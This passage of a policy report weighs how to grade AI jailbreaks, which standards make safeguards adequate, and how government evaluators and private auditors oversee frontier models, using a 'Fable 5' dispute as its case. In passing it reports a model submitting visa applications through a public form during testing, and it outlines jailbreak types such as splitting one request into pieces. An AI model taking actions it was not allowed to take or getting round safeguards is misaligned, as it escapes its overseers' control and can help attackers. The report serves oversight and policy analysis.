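The evidence on uplift is weaker. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots combined it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". If so, the uplift is the time saved, which can matter a great deal to an impatient or disorganised attacker. The natural way to measure it would be to have a control group work on the same plans with only a search engine, but GAO mentions no such group in the report's highlights. The tests also have little relevance to the Fable 5 dispute,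 since they covered physical attacks, not hacking.

### Grading a jailbreak

A count of successful attacks gives a trivial bypass the same weight as a disastrous one. Developers have therefore started drafting severity scales similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* said practitioners should closely watch Anthropic's June announcement of such a scale. The most recent proposal, from the Frontier Model Forum, grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's November report, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

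The draft Anthropic published after Fable 5's relaunch rates jailbreaks on five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer adds up points for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. If an attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Ease of weaponisation accounts for the attacker's skill with AI models, while hacking skill counts under capability gain. A public technique gets full marks for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

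In a hypothetical narrow safeguard failure, a researcher gets a model to write attack code for one known flaw in one brand of pump controller, and reports it privately. In a hypothetical universal one, somebody posts a short text online that makes the model help with any kind of hacking.

| Axis | Narrow case | Universal case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low: it saves a skilled attacker about a day | Top score: expert-level help with severe consequences |
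| Breadth | Zero: it works on one flaw | Top score: it works on every kind of attack tried |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low: it takes dozens of skilled attempts | Top score: it works first time for anyone |
| Discoverability | Zero: only the researcher and the developer know it | Top score: it is public |
| Level | Probably CJS-1 | CJS-4 |

The total sets a minimum level, which a scorer can raise but not lower. If the pump controller in the narrow case turned out to run half of a country's waterworks, the scorer could raise the level because that single output is so dangerous. Other reasons to raise it include a flaw that will take a long time to fix, or one that gets worse in combination with others.

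Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been dangerous, but finding it today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner already detects it.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain, because weaker models produced the same outputs. But it is unclear whether a scorer should rate only the outputs in a report or everything the same technique could produce. This ambiguity may explain much of the June disagreement between Anthropic and the NSA. To make a scale usable, its designers have to specify which to rate. If they choose the technique, someone has to try it on harder targets before scoring it.

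The scale is better suited to deciding how fast to respond to a jailbreak than to judging a model's safeguards. A powerful technique scores lower while only a trusted tester knows it, and its score rises sharply when it leaks. The leak makes a response more urgent, but the safeguards were just as weak before it.

A shared scale also doesn't settle who does the scoring. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticizes developers for grading jailbreaks reported by outsiders against opaque rubrics, and proposes that they publish the rubrics. Anthropic's draft is a step towards that. But scoring capability gain and breadth requires judgment, and a developer that scores its own product has an obvious reason to score it low. The rule against lowering the total doesn't help if the scores were already too low.

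### Five standards of adequacy

The strictest rule under discussion is that a model should have no known bypass. Officials reportedly asked for something close to this in June. The rule is simple, but GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) found that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, so it would ban them all. It also gives developers a reason to test less, since a developer that hires fewer testers will know of fewer bypasses. Fable 5 failed this standard before it launched, because UK AISI had already found a jailbreak, and it still failed on 1 July if even a fraction of a percent of attempts with Amazon's technique got through.

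A more lenient rule tolerates narrow jailbreaks but no universal ones. Anthropic took a similar position in June. The rule makes sense for many attacks, because a hacker usually has to complete several different steps and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one. But a narrow jailbreak can still be too dangerous to tolerate. If one unlocked only working instructions for a single pandemic virus, few people would call the safeguards adequate.

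Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so by its account the model passed. But the definition of a universal jailbreak leaves some room for argument. UK AISI's jailbreak unlocked more than one specific behaviour but did not reliably get the model through a long attack. That may or may not count as unlocking "a whole class" of harmful behaviours, depending on how narrowly the classes are drawn. An evaluator would need a list of tasks, written in advance, and a rule for how many of them a technique must unlock.

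Other people use a no-uplift standard, under which safeguards are adequate if an attacker who gets past them gains nothing they couldn't get from models already available. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is an argument of this kind, and Fable 5 met the standard if that comparison is right and complete. The standard makes sense for a single release, since blocking what everybody can already get elsewhere doesn't protect anyone.

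But the least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) examines a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyber exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw it. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI published its own assessment the same month and also rated the model's cyber abilities highly.

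If GLM-5.3 counts as an available tool, a bypass of Fable 5 that would have given attackers substantial uplift in June might give them little by October, even though Fable 5's safeguards had not improved. Two developers could even each excuse a bypass by pointing out that the other's model already offers the same help. A government could partly avoid this by measuring uplift against a fixed list of tools and updating the list only after a public decision. But it can't ignore a dangerous model that anyone can download, because strict limits on the other models would then mostly burden defenders.

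An absolute limit avoids this drift. For example, a rule might allow a model to add no more than a certain number of serious attacks per year, whatever other developers do. The closest current proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have US agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and specify which safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the proposal does not set a maximum number of attacks.

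A numerical limit is very hard to apply because nobody can estimate the risk well. Suppose 100 capable groups try to misuse a model each year, each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and each success has a 1% chance of causing a serious attack that would not otherwise have happened. Multiplying these gives one attack per decade. If each of the three guesses could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from one attack in 270 years to nearly three a year. Testing the safeguards improves only the estimate of the 10% figure.

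There was no official risk limit or public risk estimate for Fable 5, so nobody can say whether it would have met a limit. Hazard levels would have been easier to apply. The underlying model's success at writing exploits would presumably have put it at a high hazard level for cyberattacks, and an examiner could have checked whether the required safeguards were there. FAR.AI suggests a similar check in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of defences that at least some developers already use in their products. Such lists are practical, but a model with every defence on the list can still be too dangerous, particularly if the whole industry's defences are weak.

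The remaining option is to weigh risks against benefits, as drug regulators do when they approve a medicine with side effects. It is the only one of the five that takes into account the programmers whom a classifier blocks, or the hospitals that use a model to repair their software. But the people who benefit may not be the people who get hurt, and the developer profits either way. The benefits are also easier to document than the risk of a rare disaster, because the developer can point to thousands of satisfied customers while the ministry can only describe a scenario.

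Under this approach, leaving Fable 5 online on 12 June while Anthropic worked on a repair was probably the better choice, because the demonstrated uplift was small and hundreds of millions of people had access to the product. That conclusion would change if the NSA had evidence that the technique unlocked much stronger abilities. It is harder to say whether the repair was worthwhile without knowing how much it raised the rate of false alarms.

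So the same model clearly fails one standard, passes two if Anthropic's evidence is right, and may or may not pass an absolute limit. A government or developer that picks its standard after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. No single standard seems good enough. A sensible combination might forbid any bypass, however narrow, that gives real help with mass-casualty weapons, judge everything else by uplift over a fixed list of tools, and cap how many legitimate requests the safeguards may block. People would still argue about the numbers, but they could do so before a release.

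### Who has to prove what

Safeguard tests often end without a clear answer, and the burden of proof then determines whether the model is available. An unclear result keeps the model off the market if the developer must prove that the safeguards are adequate, but the model stays available if the government must prove that they are not.

Before a release, the developer should carry the burden of showing that its safeguards are adequate. It knows the system best, holds most of the data, and, unlike the public, can usually get better evidence by delaying the launch. Nuclear operators and drug companies already work under such a rule. The main objection is that nobody can prove a model safe, and that a cautious official could always ask for one more test. This is a good argument against requiring proof that no jailbreak exists, but a much weaker one against requiring the developer to meet a stated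 target. For example, a government could require 95% confidence that a specified kind of attacker succeeds in less than 0.1% of attempts. The developer would then know that it needed to test about 3,000 varied attacks and have all of them fail.

After a release, more of the burden of proof should move to whoever wants to change the situation, because customers have built the model into their work and a shutdown would harm them immediately. A government that wants to withdraw a model should have to show at least a bypass that others can reproduce and an answer that would help an attacker. This is a modest demand, because a single reproducible success can show that a safeguard has a hole, while testers need thousands of failed attacks to support a claim that it is strong. Once the government has shown a hole, the developer is better placed to prove that it is harmless or fixed.

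The amount of evidence needed also depends on the size of the possible harm. Waiting for solid proof is reasonable when the worst outcome is a defaced website, but not when it is an epidemic. A government may therefore need to impose a temporary restriction based on weak evidence, as long as it must produce stronger evidence to extend it.

A user or agency claiming that safeguards are too strict should show which legitimate tasks the model refuses. But only the developer can see how often this happens across all its users, so it should have to disclose its false-alarm rate or accept an outside estimate.

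Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to answer Amazon's report in June, because the report contained a reproducible bypass and exploit code. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would have been a serious answer. The burden, which in practice fell on Anthropic, would then have shifted to the government. It would have had to show, perhaps with the NSA's evidence, that the technique could do more than the report demonstrated, or let the model stay online during the repair.

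## Government evaluators

Some evidence about attackers is available only to governments. For example, the intelligence service that advises the ministry worried about attack code for pump controllers may know that a foreign group has spent months mapping one brand of controller. A private tester without that information might try the jailbreak on another brand, measure little uplift and call the problem minor. The NSA could have had similar information when it judged that someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, but it has published nothing to show that it did.

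A public evaluator can have stronger legal powers than a private one. A legislature can authorize it to test a model with the safeguards off, read the developer's monitoring logs and fine a company that refuses access, whereas a private tester has only the access its contract allows. Because a public evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees, it can report bad results without losing a client.

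A government evaluator is only partly free of clients. Governments buy frontier models for their own use and want their own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. An intelligence agency like the NSA has a further interest, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. It gains from early access to a model that finds unknown flaws, and it may gain more if those flaws stay unrepaired for a while.

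Public evaluators have other weaknesses. A politician who dislikes a finding may be able to replace the person who made it. Developers pay the same experts far more than a civil service can. Developers will also struggle to answer secret evidence, because they may never see it. The United States had all three problems in 2026.

### The US process on paper

The current US process comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian agency that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure) 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models and a voluntary arrangement for reviewing the most capable ones. All three had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department.

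The test measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies develop the test together, but the executive order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has reached it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets it to mean that the director designates models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake.

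Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, notes that the decision goes to an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The choice makes some sense because the NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but it also makes the process harder for outsiders to check. Cooley contrasts the secret US threshold with the European Union's public criteria for classifying AI systems.

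Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These organisations get the model early, for instance to repair critical infrastructure. The order sets no date or condition for the public release that follows.

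All of this is formally voluntary. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance. But that clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Fable 5. A developer can decline the review without violating the order and still face a restriction under another law.

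The order is also of little use for settling a dispute over safeguards, because its test measures what a model can do and its text sets no requirement for how well the safeguards must work. A designation would have shown that Fable 5's underlying model was very good at hacking, which Anthropic had already published, but not whether Fable 5's classifiers were good enough. The threshold is also limited to hacking, so a model that was mediocre at writing exploits but excellent at designing pathogens would fall below it.

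The order also provides no next step if reviewers find something alarming on day 29. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model can't sue under it.

### The August framework and the lawsuit

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

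Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings and talked to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing to get the text, collects those reports. The framework apparently applies to closed-source systems whose advanced capabilities could put national security at risk, but it defines neither standard clearly. That scope may be broader than the order's, which covers only hacking. During a 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and officials from several parts of the administration would examine it. The developer's employees would have restricted access to the model. If those restrictions are tight, the developer's engineers could struggle to repair a bypass during the month when reviewers are most likely to find one.

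The framework exempts open-source models and places no limits on them after release. This exemption is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Only a review before release can change the outcome.

An unnamed White House official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Treasury. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the public can't trust the administration to act in good faith, because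 it has used regulation to favour some companies and has retaliated against AI companies before. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

The government responded quickly at first, releasing 132 pages by mid-September, but these were so heavily redacted that Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, which total 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

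Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records. The framework, dated 31 July, is seven pages long, so it probably leaves a lot to officials' judgement. In another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, the government told AI labs which trusted partners it had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government cited only one record for the scheme's legal authority, a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

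The government's reasons for withholding the emails seem stronger than its reasons for keeping the whole framework secret. It withheld the emails partly because the names in them come from developers' confidential customer lists, and hackers would like to know which organisations have an unreleased model. For the framework, the government cited national security, but the exemption it used protects only classified information, and in August the official quoted by Axios seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. Officials had also shown it to private companies. They may have classified it since, or the August remark may have been careless. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

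The NSA has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could tune a model to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish who reviews a model, what a developer has to show and how long a decision takes without revealing the questions or the customers' names. It says it cannot separate out any part of the records for release.

### A restriction without an order

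In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy notes that this happened without any public order. In early July, OpenAI got approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. If the company and the government disagreed about the safeguards between those dates, neither raised a formal dispute.

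The pre-release restriction on GPT-5.6 was much better for customers than what happened to Fable 5. Nobody had yet built GPT-5.6 into their work, so a short delay caused them little disruption, and the vetted partners could start repairing their systems in the meantime. Restricting a model before release also gives testers time to look for jailbreaks while few people can exploit them.

But outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction was justified. The government may have found a serious weakness that OpenAI then fixed, or found nothing and merely wanted more time. OpenAI's consent is weak evidence either way, because the company had just watched the government force a rival to withdraw its two newest models. A smaller developer in the same position would learn nothing from the episode about how to get its own model approved.

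Since then, it has become even harder to tell a request from a requirement. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force (the administration's preferred term for AI is "super intelligence") declared that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through a public form during testing. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

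### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could in principle serve as a civilian check on the NSA's judgement. But according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, the centre got a new director in April, and the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director ever since. The centre gets $10 million a year, which is about $2 million for each of the roughly five frontier developers if it spends nothing on foreign models.

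Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, also told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had about six months earlier invited both men to help manage the centre.

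The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement said that President Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership for the benefit of Americans. In October, a White House official had given The Information a more direct explanation, saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

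That explanation is plausible. The government handled the Fable 5 dispute through at least three departments, and officials asked Anthropic for different things at different times. Some people also hope the White House's attention will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials will alter or bury its findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has publicly shown that the White House changed a test result.

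The centre was never independent of the president, who can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time. But if its testers move to the office that decides whether to restrict a model, it becomes harder to establish later what they had found before the decision. It is already unclear what they had found before the June order, and the only public account of CAISI's favourable retest of Fable 5 comes from Anthropic.

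Publishing the centre's methods and numbers would help protect its conclusions, perhaps more than any change in the reporting lines, because other laboratories could repeat the work and an official who changed a conclusion would risk exposure. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, and members of Congress began asking why in August. It did publish an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September. If it now publishes only on foreign models, outsiders have lost the assessments that bear most directly on disputes between the US government and American developers.

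### Testing without the power to decide

UK AISI, part of the British government's technology department, can find out a lot even though it can't require a company to hand over a model, change a safeguard or delay a launch. The Associated Press puts its budget at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's.

The institute's quick jailbreaks of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that its funding pays for good work. Developers benefit from cooperating because they get free expert testing, and because customers value a favourable result from a respected government institute more than one from the company's own staff.

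Government testers probably benefit from their lack of power. A company has less reason to hide weaknesses from a tester it knows can't block a release, and ministers have less reason to pressure testers whose findings don't automatically lead to a restriction.

The developer still decides whether to launch, and it can do so before the tests are over, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the institute had found a universal jailbreak on the evening before the launch, it could only have warned the company and the British government. Cooperation could also end quickly if a developer took offence at a finding, or if another government blocked foreign access, as the United States did in June.

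Britain's arrangement is close to ideal for finding out what a jailbreak can do, but someone else has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### Proposed repairs

Three proposals are meant to keep the advantages of public evaluation while reducing the damage from politics, secrecy and weak staffing. One would have federally funded research centres check the government's assessments. Helen Toner favours a new technical agency that carries out regular reviews. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing officials, called resident examiners, inside the developers.

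The table compares them with the current arrangements. It is based on the assumptions that the new agency would follow the usual pattern for a US federal agency and that the resident examiners would follow that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at power plants and recovers most of its costs from the industry.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who tests | Who decides |
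|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US process | The president, who chooses the NSA's director | Taxpayers | Federal agencies | The NSA's director on whether a model is covered; formally, the developer on release |
| UK AISI | The British government | Taxpayers | The institute's staff | The developer |
| Research centres | The Department of War | Mainly the Department of War | The centres | Federal agencies with security clearance |
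| New technical agency | The president, with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers, through Congress | The agency's staff | The agency, if Congress gives it the power |
| Resident examiners | The regulator | Mostly the companies, through fees | The examiners | The regulator |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes having non-profit research centres assess developers' models. These centres work almost entirely for the federal government and include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience with AI and cybersecurity, so the government could start using them within the existing system. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers whose models they would assess. An extra assessor would add time and expense,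 but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that a water company left off the list could find out why.

This is the easiest of the three repairs to carry out, and it would help with staffing straight away. It would do less for independence than it first appears, because the centres would be checking the NSA's work on behalf of the Department of War, which includes the NSA and provides most of the centres' funding. They might still do it honestly, since their scientists have professional reputations to protect. Sending their reports to Congress and the department at the same time would be a simple improvement. The proposal also concentrates on how the government assesses a model's capabilities, so someone would still have to write a standard for safeguards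 before the centres could judge whether a developer had met it.

A new agency could have that job from the start. It could hire for technical skill, pay more than the ordinary civil service if Congress allowed it, and keep its testing separate from the NSA's intelligence work. Regular reviews would help in a dispute because the agency's staff would already know how a developer's safeguards worked when a report like Amazon's arrived. In June, officials had about a day to assess Fable 5.

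The drawback of a new agency is the time it would take to set up. Congress would have to pass a law, and the agency would then have to find specialists whom developers also want to hire. It could also face political pressure, since a president would normally choose its head and Congress could cut its budget after an unwelcome finding. Requiring the agency by law to publish its results by a fixed date would make interference more visible, but wouldn't prevent it.

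Resident examiners would know the most about each developer. Safeguards change between launches. A company might loosen a classifier because customers complain about false alarms, for instance, and an examiner in the building could notice the same week. If every examiner used the same hazard scale, a developer could check whether its rivals had to meet the same requirements at the same level of danger. In the June dispute, an examiner could have tried Amazon's technique on harder targets that evening, with the safeguards on and off.

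But people who work alongside a company's staff every day tend to start seeing things as they do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to other plants after some years for this reason. Rotation would be harder with AI because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Any of them could also offer a good examiner several times a government salary. Barring examiners from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave would reduce the temptation, but it would also make the post less attractive to the best-qualified candidates.

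## Private auditors

Private firms can pay technical staff more than most governments can, and a developer can hire such a firm without waiting for Congress to create an agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of frontier AI auditors with deep access to non-public information. Some of the authors stand to gain from the idea because they work for organisations that could do these audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, which both test frontier models. They nonetheless say openly that an ordinary audit can prove little.

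### How an audit would run

Suppose the developer in the pump-controller dispute hires an auditor. They first agree on the audit's scope. A narrow audit would cover one product and its classifier, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can miss dangers elsewhere. For example, the developer may have given a large customer a version with weaker filters. Or it may protect its public product well but store the model so carelessly that a thief could copy it and run it without the classifier.

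The auditor also needs a standard, which can come from the developer's own policies, the law or the industry's best practice. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. An auditor who has only the developer's framework may find that the company kept its promises but still not answer the ministry's question. If the company promised only to stop universal jailbreaks, failing to stop a technique that splits one request into a dozen pieces may not break that promise.

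To gather evidence, the auditor attacks the model with the classifier on and off, reads the developer's test results and interviews the people who approved the release. It should also rerun some of the developer's tests and confirm that the model it is testing is the one customers use. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor infer that the withheld evidence is unfavorable to the developer, as auditors in other fields do. They also recommend that the auditor write down its questions, measurements and pass marks before it sees any results.

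The developer then sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors or add evidence. If the developer still disagrees, the auditor records the objection and its own answer, and an arbitrator can take up whatever the two cannot resolve. The final opinion states what the auditor examined, how much assurance it offers, what it concluded and why, and what the developer should fix. The developer's board gets the full report, and regulators sometimes do too. The public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

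An audit opinion can become misleading within days because developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues propose that an opinion lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds, such as when the developer loosens a filter. They suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the live system automatically. Under that scheme, Amazon's report would have triggered one review of Fable 5 in June, and the new classifier would have triggered another.

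### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can conclude | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
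| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's test results hold up and it followed its release rules, in the areas sampled | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The records account for all major training runs and deployments | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Wholly new ways of evading the checks |

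The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and the authors admit that some professions would not call this an audit. An AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on evidence it gathers itself, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would exploit every chance to cheat. For that case, the authors turn to the methods countries use to verify arms-control treaties.

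In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at AAL-1, and could reach AAL-2 by mid-year with investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but cost is a weak objection to the lower levels, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

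The lower levels could be more useful than they sound in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, because that dispute did not depend on whether Anthropic had hidden something. An AAL-1 auditor would have had enough access to try Amazon's technique on harder targets, but such an audit takes weeks and officials acted within about a day. A newly hired firm could at best have tested the repair before the relaunch, though one that already knew the system might have helped before the order.

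### What the laws require

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California enacted two laws in September that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them. A federal bill is pending.

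| Law or bill | Status | Who is covered | Who approves and pays the auditor | How often | If auditor and developer disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No accrediting body; the developer chooses and pays | Yearly | The auditor reports the violation; the attorney general can sue |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 2028 | Developers that volunteer | The state designates auditors; the developer may pay | No required interval | No binding ruling; a court can consider the audit in a lawsuit over harm |
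| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registry due by 2029 | Auditors | Auditors register with the state | No required interval | People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state |
| Federal draft, now the FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Large frontier developers | The Commerce Department licenses auditors; the developer hires one | Yearly in the FRONTIER Act | Under the draft, the auditor reports to the department and can refer violations to prosecutors |

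An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has published a safety framework and followed it, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (an official version from before final passage) calls for "demonstrated competence" but doesn't assign anyone to certify it. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of technology companies, told legislators that the audits would be an impossible burden because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. "Impossible" seems too strong, because an auditor doesn't need new standards to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and Illinois left almost 18 months between the signing and the first audits. Without recognised standards, though, two competent auditors could well reach different conclusions about the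 same developer.

The Illinois bill also contains a useful rule on uplift, which keeps a careless competitor from lowering the standard for everyone. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion to excuse a jailbreak by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer, as Anthropic argued in June. The developer could still point to a published description of the flaw.

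If an Illinois auditor finds a material violation, the auditor must explain it in the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine for skipping the audit would be roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit, so compliance probably depends more on developers' concern for their reputation than on the penalty.

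California's SB 813 relies on incentives to encourage audits. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm treats an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. A favourable audit might therefore help a developer in court, but the law gives a company that expects a bad result little reason to volunteer. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed an earlier version that would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. The final law leaves the work to an existing agency and to working groups, which must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

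From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out the audits it covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and the state can remove auditors from the registry for breaking the rules. Registration makes auditors identifiable and gives them a reason to follow the rules, but it is weaker evidence of skill than an examination or a review of their past work.

The federal proposal would give auditors much more responsibility. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Licensed auditors would check compliance and also assess whether a developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it. ARI's own blueprint would never delegate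 that judgement of adequacy to private examiners. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, and for three years would override state laws on the development of AI models, probably including Illinois's audit requirement.

The sponsors introduced a separate bill on 23 July. They developed it as part of the same framework, according to the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require yearly audits of large developers and place further duties on "very large" ones, according to BillTrack50's summary. The advocacy group ARI published its assessment under the title *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill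 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

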